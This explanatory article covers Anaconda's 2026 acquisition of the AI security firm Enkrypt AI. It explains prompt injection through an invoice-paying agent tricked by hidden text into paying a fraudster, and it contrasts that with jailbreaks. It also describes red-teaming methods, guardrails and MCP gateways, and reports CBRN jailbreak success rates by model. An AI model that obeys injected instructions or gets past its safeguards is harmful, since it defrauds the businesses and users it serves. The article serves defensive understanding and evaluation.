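# Anaconda's acquisition of the AI security firm Enkrypt AI

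## What did Anaconda buy, and who are the two companies?

On 4 August 2026, Anaconda, a company in Austin, Texas, that distributes software for the Python programming language, announced that it had acquired Enkrypt AI. Enkrypt AI is a Boston start-up that makes security products for AI systems. Some of these products attack a system before it is deployed to find out where it fails. Others filter its inputs, outputs and actions once it is in use.

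Anaconda (2026) described the purchase as complete in its press release but did not disclose the price or whether it had paid in cash or shares. It told existing users that nothing would change in Enkrypt AI's products, plans or support on the day of the announcement, but did not say how long that would remain true. The companies were already working towards a unified platform, with details to follow. SecurityInfoWatch, a trade publication, reported the deal a day later without adding any terms. In November 2026 Anaconda was selling the products as "Enkrypt AI by Anaconda" and still telling existing customers that their products, plans and support continued unchanged.

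Anaconda bought all of Enkrypt AI, including its team. In a joint post for Anaconda on the day of the announcement, chief executives David DeSanto of Anaconda and Sahil Agarwal of Enkrypt AI said the technology tests AI systems before release, applies filters while they are in use, secures the other software they depend on, and turns laws and standards such as the European Union's AI Act into automatic rules. Enkrypt AI was the last of three companies that Anaconda bought within six months in 2026, after Outerbounds and Kilo Code.

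### Anaconda

Peter Wang and Travis Oliphant founded Anaconda in 2012 as Continuum Analytics, early in the year according to Oliphant's *NumFOCUS past and future* (2017). The company later renamed itself after its best-known product. According to Anaconda's published history, the founders wanted to bring free scientific software written in Python to business computing. The company's early income came largely from consulting and support, along with a $6 million contract from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In 2016 the company began shifting to selling software products.

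Most of the software Anaconda offers is free. A package is ready-made code, such as code for querying a database, that programmers install instead of writing their own. Many packages work only if other packages, called dependencies, are also installed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anaconda raises $150M+ to speed up Python-based AI projects* (2025). Those have dependencies of their own, and two packages may need different versions of the same third one. Anaconda's founders created a free tool called conda, which finds compatible versions and installs them. A distribution is a collection of packages already chosen, built and tested as a set. The standard Anaconda installer holds more than 300 packages, according to Anaconda's *Installers & Packages*, and the company maintains thousands more on its servers.

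Anaconda charges for this curation. It builds packages from their source code, scans them for known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) and adds a cryptographic signature so that users can detect later tampering. Under Anaconda's *Terms of Service*, individuals, eligible universities and charities, and companies with up to 200 employees and contractors pay nothing, while larger businesses need a paid plan. SunPy's *Anaconda packages are not “free”* (2024), a notice from a free-software project for solar physics, warns that simply fetching packages from Anaconda's default online channel can create a legal duty to pay, so users may owe money without realising it. A listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud marketplace, prices the licences at $180 per user for the smallest customers and $600 for businesses.

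Anaconda also earns income from other technology companies. Anyone who builds its packages into a product for third parties must buy a separate licence. Microsoft holds one that lets its cloud customers use the packages commercially on Azure without paying Anaconda themselves. For licensing, Anaconda's terms of service count automated systems and AI agents as "users", as well as people, which suits a company moving into AI.

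Anaconda's figures for its reach show that it is very widely used, but they are too loosely defined to show much more. Anaconda reports 5 million users in 2016, 15 million in 2018 and 40 million in 2023, and its August 2026 announcement gives "over 52 million". None of these figures comes with a definition of a user or a method of counting. The same announcement credits Anaconda with 21 billion downloads "and growing", the same number it gave in July 2025.

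On 31 July 2025 Anaconda (2025) announced that it had raised more than $150 million in a Series C, its third large round of venture funding after $40 million in 2015 and $30 million in 2021. Insight Partners, an American software investor, led the round, and Mubadala Capital of Abu Dhabi took part. The company said it was profitable, was bringing in more than $150 million a year from subscriptions and other recurring contracts, and would spend part of the new money on acquisitions.

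Press reports of the round usually include a valuation of $1.5 billion, which does not appear in Anaconda's release. Reuters' *AI startup Anaconda raises $150 million in Series C funding* (2025) traces the number to Bloomberg News, which cited one unnamed person familiar with the matter. CRN's *Anaconda Raises $150M In New Funding, Expands Management Ranks* attributes it to the company itself. The valuation is probably about right, but it comes from press reports, whereas Anaconda stated its recurring revenue directly.

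### Enkrypt AI

Sahil Agarwal and Prashanth Harshangi, who both hold doctorates from Yale, founded Enkrypt AI in 2022. Both companies give that year, but the technology news site VentureBeat gives 2023. Agarwal, the chief executive, trained as an applied mathematician and was previously chief AI officer at Accrete AI, where his clients included the US Department of Defense. Harshangi became chief technology officer.

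On 27 February 2024, Enkrypt AI (2024) announced a $2.35 million seed round, usually the first outside money a start-up raises. The venture firm Boldcap led the round, and Berkeley SkyDeck, Kubera VC, Arka VC, Veredas Partners, Builders Fund and individual investors also took part.

The product at that time was Sentry, a gateway that handled every question and answer passing between a company's employees and the language models they used. It could strip out personal data, block messages that looked like attacks and record who was using which model. Enkrypt AI's release presented Sentry as already in use at medium and large companies in finance and life sciences. VentureBeat reported the same week that those companies were testing it and that the start-up had no revenue yet. Both reported that Sentry had cut successful attacks on Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta, from 6% to 0.6%, but neither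 said how many attacks the percentages were based on. A later profile in Entrepreneur described the result as a tenfold fall in "hallucinations and vulnerabilities", although the original figure did not measure hallucinations, which are false statements by a model.

There is no public record of a later funding round. The company database Craft lists Enkrypt AI's total funding as $2.4 million, which is the seed round rounded up, and another database, StartupIntros, lists a single round. Such databases miss private investments, so their agreement is weak evidence. However, in May 2026 the company's team page, *Building Trust in the Agent Revolution, Together*, displayed the logos of Microsoft for Startups, Intel Liftoff and Nvidia among its investors, with no amounts. Microsoft for Startups and Intel Liftoff are support programmes for young companies, and a place in one does not imply that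 the sponsor bought shares. The same page names sixteen people as the core team. If the record is complete, Anaconda bought a very small company that had operated for more than two years on its seed money and customer revenue.

Enkrypt AI's products changed over those two years. Sentry monitored conversations, where the worst outcome is usually a bad answer or a leaked secret. As businesses began to connect language models to their email, databases and bank accounts, Enkrypt AI launched a security product for agents, then scanners and gateways for the software that agents use. Its 2026 catalogue puts agents first.

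### An office agent, and where the products act

Suppose a firm sets up an AI agent to automate part of its accounts department. The agent reads the shared inbox, picks out supplier invoices, checks each against an order and pays it.

The agent is built around a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. It processes text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones, and produces them one at a time. AI companies commonly charge by the token, which is why Anaconda's announcement contains the phrase "trillion-token enterprise". DeSanto and Agarwal put business use at up to nearly a trillion tokens a month, but don't make clear whether they mean one company or many.

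A language model on its own only produces text. It cannot open an inbox or pay a bill. To turn it into an agent, developers place it in a loop with ordinary software:

1. The software sends the model its task ("pay invoices that match an order") together with a list of tools. A tool is a single function the agent can call, such as reading an email or sending a payment.
2. The model produces a request in a fixed format: read the newest message.
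3. The software runs that tool and adds the result, here the text of the email, to what the model has received so far.
4. The model continues from the longer text, perhaps with a request to look up the order and then one to make the payment.

The loop can run for dozens of steps without a person approving any of them. The tools often come from MCP servers, programs that offer them to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The accounts department might install one server for email and another for the bank, each written by someone it doesn't know. Enkrypt AI scanned 25,000 MCP servers in the two months before the sale.

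Step 3 is the weak point because the model receives the firm's instructions and a stranger's email as parts of the same text, and nothing in that text reliably distinguishes instructions from other content. A fraudster could send an invoice with an extra line, in white letters on a white background, saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the outstanding balance should be sent to a new account. A clerk wouldn't see the line, but the model receives it like any other sentence and may act on it. This is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

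A jailbreak, by contrast, is an input that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse. An employee might ask the office agent for a forged letter from a supplier, be refused, and try again by saying the letter is a prop for a play. The user is the attacker in this case, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim and may not discover the attack until they check their bank statement.

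Red Hat, a business software company, says the most serious failures happen when an injected instruction affects what the system does, not just what the model says. The documentation for Datadog's *AI Guard*, a competing security product, uses what the programmer Simon Willison called the lethal trifecta: privileged access to systems, exposure to untrusted data, and a way to send things out. The office agent has all three, because it can move money, reads mail from anyone who knows the address, and sends payments and replies outside the firm. Without any one of them, the agent couldn't do the job the firm built it for, so the firm has to add external checks.

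Enkrypt AI's first check comes before the firm connects anything. Its MCP Scanner searches a server's source code for flaws, such as a tool that would let an attacker run commands on the machine, and the tools' descriptions for hidden instructions. Enkrypt AI's *Secure Your MCP Servers Before Attackers Exploit* gives an example close to this office's situation, a counterfeit email server called postmark-mcp that worked perfectly but secretly sent its maker a copy of every message. The public version of the scanner needs the source code and does not handle remote servers, so if the bank runs its MCP server on its own machines, the accounts department cannot scan it this way.

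With the tools connected, the firm can red-team its own agent, which means attacking it on purpose before others do. Enkrypt AI's product automates this. It would send invoices with hidden instructions, some in the text and some inside images, to a test copy of the office agent and see whether a payment went out. It would also try to get the agent to act with a manager's permissions. In *Continuously break your Agents*, Enkrypt AI promises a list of the failures, with steps to reproduce each one, and a set of tests to repeat before every new release. Repeating them matters because changing the model or the wording can reopen a hole that had been closed.

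The firm will already have payment rules, probably in a document. The Agent Policy Engine converts such documents, and the text of regulations, into controls that software can apply. According to Enkrypt AI's *Turn AI governance and regulation into enforceable controls*, the same controls then generate red-team tests and set what the filters enforce. For example, a rule that no payment may go to an account missing from the supplier register would become both a test case and a live restriction. Another product, the AI Data Risk Audit, would be useful if the firm trained its model on years of old correspondence, because it searches such data for personal details and planted content.

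Once the agent is at work, it is protected by guardrails, which are separate filters that check a model's inputs, outputs or actions and block those that break a policy. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio*, the manual for another vendor's system, lists the usual positions: before a message goes to the model, after the model has answered, and after it has requested a tool but before the tool runs. In the office, a filter in the first position would examine the fraudulent invoice and should catch the white text, because software reads white letters as easily as black ones. A filter in the second would check the agent's replies to suppliers for details such as another customer's bank account.

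The MCP Gateway comes last. All traffic between the agent and its MCP servers passes through it. If the filter on incoming mail has missed the hidden line, the model now issues a request to pay the fraudster's account. The gateway intercepts that request before it reaches the bank's server and can block it, change it or hold it for a person's approval, according to Enkrypt AI's *Open-source control plane for MCP tool traffic*. It also inspects tool results, which can carry injected instructions just as an email can, and logs each decision with the reason for it. The gateway is free, open-source software, but only paying customers get the central register of approved servers, the ready-made policies and the exports for auditors, according to Enkrypt AI's *Roll out MCP across your enterprise*. Red Hat also offers an MCP gateway.

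The gateway's protection depends on the rule it applies. If the firm has set it only to hold payments above €10,000, a fraudster who asks for €9,000 will get the money. A rule that checks payments against the supplier register would stop that payment, but it would also stop payments to an honest supplier that writes in to say it has changed banks.

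## Why did Anaconda want an AI security company?

Anaconda had long supplied the packages that go into AI applications, but its customers mostly relied on other companies' products to write, run and secure those applications. In 2026 it set out to sell its own products for those tasks. It bought Outerbounds in April, Kilo Code in July and Enkrypt AI in August, and announced no price for any of them.

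### The three purchases

Outerbounds is the company behind Metaflow, an open-source tool that engineers at Netflix created to run large data and AI jobs. Such a job might fetch last night's sales figures, clean them, retrain a model and compare it with the old one. Metaflow runs the steps in order, assigns each to a computer with enough power and saves its output, so that engineers can trace a bad result to its cause. Outerbounds' commercial platform does this inside the customer's own cloud account. Anaconda listed Realtor.com, GE HealthCare and Warner Brothers among Metaflow's users and promised to keep supporting it as open source. The purchase gave Anaconda tools for the late stage of building software, when a program that works on one person's laptop has to run reliably every day.

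Kilo Code, an open-source coding agent, covers the start. A developer describes a change in ordinary language, and Kilo plans it, edits the files and fixes errors. It works inside common code editors and is not tied to one AI company. Anaconda (2026) reported that Kilo had gained more than 3 million developers in sixteen months and offered them over 500 models. In Kilo's *AI on Your Own Terms*, DeSanto and Kilo's chief executive, Scott Breitenother, put Kilo's traffic at almost 10 trillion tokens a month.

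The "trillion-token enterprise" in the Enkrypt AI announcement must mean a single company that uses AI very heavily, since Kilo alone handles ten trillion tokens. At Kilo's average of about 3 million tokens per developer a month, a company would need some 300,000 developers to reach one trillion. Agents running around the clock could reach that total with far fewer people, but Anaconda also wrote of businesses racing "toward" that scale, which fits the numbers better than the slogan does.

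Enkrypt AI tests AI systems before release and protects them in use, so buying it gave Anaconda something to sell at every stage. Anaconda had claimed to cover the whole process in April, when DeSanto said that Anaconda and Outerbounds could take AI systems from idea to production and that no other platform had done so. Its next two purchases filled gaps in that coverage. Three months after DeSanto's statement, Anaconda bought the product where, in its own words, AI-native development begins, and three weeks later it bought Enkrypt AI to add security.

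DeSanto had followed this strategy before as chief product officer at GitLab, while it grew from a service for storing code into a suite for most of software development, including security. Sid Sijbrandij, who co-founded both GitLab and Kilo, said there was "almost no overlap" between Kilo and Anaconda.

### One application, from first prompt to production

The firm could build its accounts agent entirely with Anaconda's products. A developer would open Kilo in a code editor and ask for a program that reads supplier invoices and matches them to orders. Kilo would send the request through a gateway to one of its 500 models, which either the developer or Kilo could choose. The firm's administrators would set limits on the models, and any model they barred for a team would disappear from that team's list.

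The code that a coding assistant returns needs packages, such as one for reading PDF files, and assistants often choose them badly. Anaconda said that 80% of the packages they suggest carry known risks, though it gave no source and did not define a risk. According to Anaconda's *AI Workspaces*, administrators on its larger plans can write a policy that filters packages by the severity of their known flaws, by licence or by name. The policy runs again at every update, so nobody has to review each package by hand.

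The finished agent also needs a model to read the invoices, which can be different from the one that wrote its code. The developer picks one from AI Catalyst, Anaconda's catalogue of vetted models, and divides the work into steps for Outerbounds: fetch the mail, extract the amounts, find the order, request payment. A short label above a step makes the system fetch packages or models from Anaconda's own stores. The developer then uses one command to send the program to the firm's cloud, where Outerbounds runs it and records the data, model and settings used for each result.

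Enkrypt AI's tools test the agent before launch and check its traffic afterwards. Anaconda says weaknesses found in testing become rules for live use, and evidence from live use leads to new tests. If the agent pays a fraudster anyway, the firm should be able to trace the payment to the run, the model and the packages involved.

The firm could buy all of these pieces from different suppliers. It might buy them from one supplier because a single set of rules and a single record would connect them, though much of that connection has been promised but not yet delivered.

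### From checking packages to checking models

Anyone can publish a free Python package, so a company that installs one is trusting a stranger. Anaconda's older business depends on companies worrying about this. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, raise the same worry. Anaconda first responded to it before any of the three purchases, by launching AI Catalyst for AWS customers on 20 November 2025 (Anaconda, 2025).

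Anaconda's *Model Catalog* lists more than 50 models. Each comes with licence documents, benchmark results, a security score and an AI bill of materials, which records the model's version, origin and datasets. Customers keep the models in their own private cloud and can choose compressed versions that are up to five times smaller and need less hardware. CRN's *Anaconda Looks To Speed AI Development Tasks With New Offering* quotes the company pitching the catalog as a shorter list for uses where data governance, compliance and risk are serious issues.

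The catalogue has more information about a model's ability than about its behaviour under attack. In Anaconda's documentation, the benchmarks for filtering models are HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Anaconda had added overall risk scores before it bought Enkrypt AI, but a model's score is little help in judging the accounts agent, which is dangerous because of its connection to the bank. Enkrypt AI brought tests for whole agents and filters for live attacks.

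Buying Enkrypt AI also helps with a mismatch that the Kilo purchase created. Kilo offers ten times as many models as Anaconda's catalogue, so a company that enables Kilo's full list is using hundreds of models that Anaconda has not vetted. Enkrypt AI has tested more than 300 models.

The purchase also brings Anaconda a new kind of buyer, the head of security. Its usual customers have been data scientists. In May 2026, before the Kilo and Enkrypt AI deals, Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, argued that heads of security have larger and more durable budgets. Sacra also divided Anaconda's $150 million of recurring revenue by its roughly 10,000 large business customers and got about $15,000 each, the list price of 25 seats. That average is crude, but it suggests that many big companies pay Anaconda for one or two teams.

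They can also block a purchase. DeSanto and Agarwal opened their post about the deal with the story of an unnamed customer whose engineers had done a year's work in under two months by standardising on one AI company's products. When asked, neither the engineers nor their managers could say with confidence that the work was secure. Outsiders can't check the story, but if a security chief's doubts are holding back spending on agents, a company that sells agents gains from also selling products that address those doubts.

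Anaconda also had a defensive reason for the deal. Its original tool, conda, now competes with free alternatives such as Astral's uv, which many Python developers find faster and simpler. OpenAI has moved to acquire Astral, which would give it a foothold in Anaconda's main market. Sacra warned that if package management becomes cheap and easy for everyone, Anaconda may have to rely mainly on compliance work for regulated industries.

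Selling to security chiefs, however, moves Anaconda towards the buyers who know its rival JFrog best. JFrog's products store and control all kinds of software components, and it has about 7,300 customers, including roughly 82% of the Fortune 100. According to Sacra, Anaconda tends to win when a data or AI team makes the decision, while JFrog is often the default when a central security and operations team does. JFrog has also moved into models. Its *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a bill of materials much like Anaconda's, covering origin, licence, training and risk.

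### Choosing your own guardrails

As another reason for the deal, DeSanto and Agarwal argued in their post for Anaconda that companies should set their own guardrails "instead of inherited, by-default standards", and that open-weight models let them do so. A company that uses a closed model, available only through its maker's service, also takes on the maker's decisions about what the model should refuse.

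Some customers may have good reasons to want a model that refuses less. A hospital may need frank answers about overdoses, and a bank's fraud team may want realistic scam emails for training staff. If a closed model refuses these requests, they can do little except look for another model, but they can change an open-weight model's behaviour themselves.

Guardrails that run as separate filters also work with closed models. Enkrypt AI already offers its controls to companies that use ChatGPT Enterprise, and Anaconda said in August that the same would soon be possible with Anthropic's models. A company can therefore make a closed model stricter without access to its parameters, but it usually cannot make the model more permissive. The extra control that open weights give a company is largely the ability to loosen a model's restrictions.

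That freedom leaves the company responsible for safety. The maker of a closed model can watch for misuse, filter requests and fix a weakness for every customer at once, but nobody does that for a model file on the company's own machines. Fine-tuning a model, or training it further on one's own data, can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. DeSanto and Agarwal acknowledged that the flexibility "can also introduce unexpected safety or security issues". They said that more companies were turning to Enkrypt AI as a result, but gave no numbers.

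Closed models can also be unsafe. The same post cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that a widely used chatbot gave detailed answers about dangerous biological and chemical agents after someone bypassed its safeguards. Still, a company that uses a closed model starts with safeguards that someone else maintains. For a firm without its own security staff, those safeguards and a few extra filters may be the better choice. Anaconda has an interest in companies choosing open-weight models, since it distributes them and now sells the protection they need.

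Evidence on how many businesses use open models is thin. Anaconda's July newsletter, *Numerically Speaking* (2026), cites data from Vercel, which hosts web applications and passes their requests on to AI models. Open models accounted for 29% of that traffic. Their share across all businesses could be higher, because the figure excludes models that companies run on their own machines, which usually have open weights, or lower, because it excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

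The newsletter attributes the move to open models to cost and control over data, and does not mention guardrails. DeSanto and Breitenother likewise recommended open-weight models for routine work for their efficiency. Many companies probably adopt these models to save money or keep their data in-house, and then have to make the models safe themselves. If so, the argument about choosing one's own guardrails describes few customers' motives. But the market for Enkrypt AI's products may be larger than that argument suggests, because companies that never wanted to design safeguards now have to.

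### The case against the strategy

Databricks and Snowflake, which run platforms where companies store and analyse their data, are both partners and rivals of Anaconda. They work with Anaconda to bring its packages to their customers, but they are also building controls of their own. Sacra called the risk to Anaconda "platform absorption", meaning that customers come to expect such controls as a built-in feature and stop paying a separate company for them.

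Snowflake has already done this for agent security. On 14 May 2026, almost three months before Anaconda bought Enkrypt AI, Snowflake (2026) extended its guardrails against prompt injection and jailbreaks to its general-purpose agents. The guardrails check both tool calls and messages for malicious instructions, and an administrator can turn them on for the whole account with one setting. Red Hat also combines automated red-teaming with live guardrails, so the combination is not unusual.

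A company whose agents all run inside Snowflake has little reason to buy a second set of filters. But Snowflake's announcement covers only its own agent products, so it would not cover the accounts agent, which runs in another cloud. Anaconda is aiming to fill that gap. In *Close the Dev-to-Prod Gap for Good*, it acknowledges that cloud services work well inside their own ecosystems and offers to keep policies consistent across several clouds and private machines. This is worth more to customers whose AI systems are more scattered, so the most likely buyers are large companies with several clouds and a mixture of models.

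They will also ask whether the three products Anaconda bought in under four months fit together, since each has its own code, customers and way of expressing rules. Kilo is especially hard to fit in because developers chose it for its freedom, and Anaconda wants to sell their employers control over it. A long-time user, replying to Kilo's announcement, wrote that acquisitions start well and then the new owner imposes its own direction.

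A wider range of products also gives Anaconda more chances to make mistakes. Sacra noted that missing a serious vulnerability would damage trust in Anaconda's checking, which is the main thing it sells. Much of its package checking compares packages against public lists of known flaws, which gives the same result each time. Anaconda is now also vouching for AI models, which are much harder to check because the same attack may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth.

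### What Anaconda has connected so far

On the day of the Enkrypt AI deal, Anaconda was inconsistent about whether the combined platform was finished. It said in its release that the platform "now governs every step" from a developer's first prompt to production, but also promised to give details of a unified platform later. DeSanto and Agarwal wrote that any agent built on the platform has the security layer inside it, but further down they wrote that the platform "is being built".

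Outerbounds has the best record of the three. When Anaconda announced that purchase, it named features that customers could use immediately: ready-made workstations, the labels that fetch packages and models, and the commands for sending a program to production. Their release status was not entirely clear, though. In May, Anaconda's *Launch Week* marked most new products as generally available or in open beta, but it gave no status for the Outerbounds combination, and the command-line tool that included its commands was in beta.

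There is no comparable list for Enkrypt AI. On 8 September, the only later item on Anaconda's press page was the appointment of a chief financial officer. Later that month, Anaconda's product documentation index listed hundreds of pages, but none had Enkrypt, Kilo or Outerbounds in the title. The missing titles are limited evidence, because the Outerbounds features announced in April had no page of their own either.

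By late November Anaconda had reorganised its website around the combined platform, with Enkrypt AI under the heading "AI Security & Guardrails". The product pages claim more connections than the company had announced in the summer:

| Connection | What Anaconda has published | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outerbounds with packages and models | Named features and commands, April | Announced as available |
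| Kilo with vetted packages and models | "Not a capability available today" in July; side by side in one workspace in November | Marketing claim |
| Kilo with Outerbounds | An offer to bring projects forward from Kilo | Marketing claim |
| Enkrypt AI with Kilo | Company policy applied to Kilo, Claude Code and Codex | Marketing claim |
| Enkrypt AI with AI Catalyst | A policy engine for models from "a wide catalog", with no mention of AI Catalyst | Unclear |
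| Enkrypt AI with Outerbounds | Separate parts that customers can add over time | No specific link described |

These are sales pages, without the instructions, version numbers or release dates that would let a customer confirm a feature. The link between Enkrypt AI and Kilo is the most specific of the new claims, but it may have nothing to do with Anaconda owning both products, since it applies equally to Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Anaconda's site menu also lists vetted MCP servers alongside vetted packages and models. Enkrypt AI's scanner would be an obvious tool for that vetting, but the menu doesn't show whether Anaconda uses it.

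## How does Enkrypt AI test models, and what do the results show?

Enkrypt AI has explained its automated red-teaming in research papers that outsiders can examine. The basic method is to send a model many harmful requests and measure the percentage of unsafe answers. That percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on the requests, the number of attempts and how the answers are judged.

### From a list of harms to a score

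According to Enkrypt AI's *What is AI Red Teaming?*, a customer describes its system, chooses the risks or regulations it cares about and selects the kinds of attack to use. The platform then writes test prompts, sends them to the system, judges the answers and returns a scored report.

Writing good prompts is the hard part. If someone asks a language model for a thousand harmful requests, it tends to repeat a few ideas with small changes. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE-RT*, published Enkrypt AI's way around this, which gives the model a detailed list of topics to work through:

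1. The team took an existing classification of harms, with 6 broad categories and 32 subcategories, and had a language model split it into 320 narrow topics.
2. Another model, which the team chose because it rarely refuses, wrote background texts on each topic. Long texts bring up details that a list of topics would miss.
3. A model turned each text into nine kinds of request, then rewrote them over several rounds to make them more varied.
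4. The model under test answered the requests.
5. A judge, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4o, marked each answer as safe or unsafe.

The team produced 51,000 prompts this way. The usual way to score the answers is the attack success rate:

Attack success rate = unsafe answers ÷ total attempts × 100%

A model that gives 30 unsafe answers to 200 prompts scores 15%. In the SAGE-RT paper, however, Kumar and colleagues used the same name for the share of categories in which at least one prompt drew an unsafe answer. They sent each of ten models 3,000 prompts, 500 for each broad category, and all ten scored 100% on those categories. A model can reach that score without failing often, since one that failed on only one prompt in a hundred would have a 99% chance of failing at least once in 500 tries.

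The scores for narrow topics are more informative. They ranged from 21% for Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, to 91% for Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o at 63%. Each topic got about 11 prompts on average, so GPT-4o could have scored 63% with only about 9% of its answers unsafe. The paper warns that a score of 100% does not mean every prompt worked.

This list of topics probably explains the "more than 300 attack categories" that Anaconda advertised when it bought the company. Enkrypt AI describes its risk list as having 6 categories and 300 subtypes, close to the 6 categories and 320 topics in SAGE-RT. Most of the 300 are therefore likely to be kinds of harm, such as a type of weapon, and not methods of attack. But Enkrypt AI uses its labels loosely and includes prompt injection, which is a method, among the "300+ risk categories" for agents. A buyer who wants to know how many ways the product can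 attack a system needs a count of attack methods. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, by Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), reports such a count for a rival product from their company, Dreadnode, which has more than 45 attacks and more than 450 ways of altering a prompt.

### The October 2025 study

Enkrypt AI's most detailed public test covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral. All five authors worked at Enkrypt AI. The paper appeared at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

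The team used the SAGE-RT method to write 200 new prompts, 50 for each of the four weapon types. It added 180 from FORTRESS, a benchmark that pairs harmful prompts with harmless counterparts. Every model received each prompt in three forms: as a direct request, with its text disguised, and inside a misleading context. The misleading context was the strongest attack. Two people rated each answer as safe or unsafe, and arbitration settled their disagreements. They agreed closely, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

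The table gives the median attack success rate of the ten models.

| Form of request | 200 new prompts | Harmful FORTRESS prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| Disguised text | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| Strongest attack type | 86.0% | 81.1% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 13% overall and Mistral Small 94%, a gap of 81 percentage points. Depending on the form of attack, Claude Opus 4 scored between 2% and 28%, and Mistral Small between 89% and 96%. The overall rates are a fairer comparison than the paper's headline range of 2% to 96%, which compares one model's best result with the other's worst.

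Some models that resisted direct requests did badly against stronger attacks. The success rate rose from 27% for direct requests to 84% for stronger attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 86% on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Across all models and attacks, it was 57.1%. Of the four weapon types, chemical weapons had the highest median success rate, at 71.3%, and nuclear weapons the lowest, at 55.1%. Requests to make a dangerous material more harmful succeeded 92.9% of the time.

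The company's publicity gives different numbers. Enkrypt AI's web page *A red team study on CBRN capabilities among frontier models* reports 38.2% for direct requests, 81.7% for the strongest attacks and a range across models of 18.9% to 84.3%. A press release, reprinted by CIO Influence as *Enkrypt AI Releases Groundbreaking CBRN Red Teaming Study, Uncovering Major Safety Gaps*, gives the same range but puts Claude Opus 4 at 14.3%, below the 18.9% minimum. It also lists a Mistral model that is not in the paper. Both texts repeat the 92.9% figure, but the web page presents it as a worst case and the press release attributes it to a prompting technique.

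These undated texts may describe an earlier round of testing. The paper is the better source because it explains its method, but its count is also wrong. It reports 11,400 answers, which is the total for the 380 harmful prompts in three forms on ten models. This total leaves out the harmless FORTRESS prompts, although the paper gives results for them too.

Most of the ten models are now out of date. Six came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both since released newer models. In August 2026 the security company F5 was already ranking Claude Opus 5 and two GPT-5.6 models, according to its *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026). Companies can still run the two Llama 4 models because anyone can download them. It is hard to tell which version the Mistral result applies to because the paper lists the model as "mistral-small-latest", a label that is reassigned to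 each new version.

Enkrypt AI does not seem to have a newer study that describes its method and results in comparable detail. The reports listed in its *Research Reports* cover models from DeepSeek, AI21 and Mistral and date from January to May 2025. Anaconda now advertises more than 50,000 evaluations for each of over 300 models, which would be at least 15 million results. A buyer would learn more from a few hundred of them with the prompts and judging rules attached.

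### What an unsafe answer is worth to an attacker

In the CBRN study, an answer could count as unsafe without helping anyone build a weapon. Raters used three classes of unsafe answer: harmful content, harmful content with a warning, and harmful content repeated from the prompt with nothing substantial added. Kumar and colleagues did not say how many answers fell into each class or test whether any instructions would work. They also acknowledged earlier findings that an attacker's main obstacle was practical laboratory skill, which a text answer doesn't supply.

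OpenAI used a stricter rule when it trained its own automated attacker. It rejected jailbreaks in which the prompt already contained the forbidden material and the model only had to rework it, because the user would learn nothing new (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*).

A jailbroken model can still give useful answers. In *Security Stress Test*, the research group FAR.AI reported attack success rates of 98% to 100% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that kept nearly all its usefulness in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using 28 jailbreaks, mostly from experienced red-teamers. An unsafe answer from a weak model may be useless because the model lacks the necessary knowledge. That limit offers less protection as models improve, so the same attack success rate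 becomes more worrying.

### Why the same model can get different scores

In the CBRN study, results depended heavily on the choice of prompts. Direct requests to the same models succeeded 33.8% of the time with Enkrypt AI's prompts and 60.3% with those from FORTRESS. Some test prompts are also poor examples of harm. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined ten "harmful" prompts about politics from a well-known jailbreaking study and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Enkrypt AI has sensibly kept its full set of CBRN prompts private to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't check them in the same way.

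An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge that scores the model's answers. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same answers from two Llama models. With one attack method, a human rater found success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%, while the automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two judges disagreed about whether the older or newer model was more vulnerable. Only five of the 76 red-teaming papers the team reviewed had developed their own definition of harm.

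Even a judge that is equally accurate on two models can make one of them look worse. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

Expected score = true rate × share of unsafe answers caught + (1 − true rate) × share of safe answers wrongly flagged

Two equally unsafe models can get different scores even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose each model gives unsafe answers half the time. On the first, the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones, so the expected score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the expected score is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models.

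Enkrypt AI used two human raters in its CBRN study, which was a strength, since automated judges are far more common. Its commercial tests almost certainly rely on automated judges, because people could not rate 50,000 answers for every model. The 0.87 agreement between the human raters therefore does not show how accurate a customer's report is.

The number of attempts can affect the score more than any other factor. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 1% chance per attempt, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B each prompt in a set 50 times, without a jailbreak, and got unsafe answers to 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in an earlier study reached 88%.

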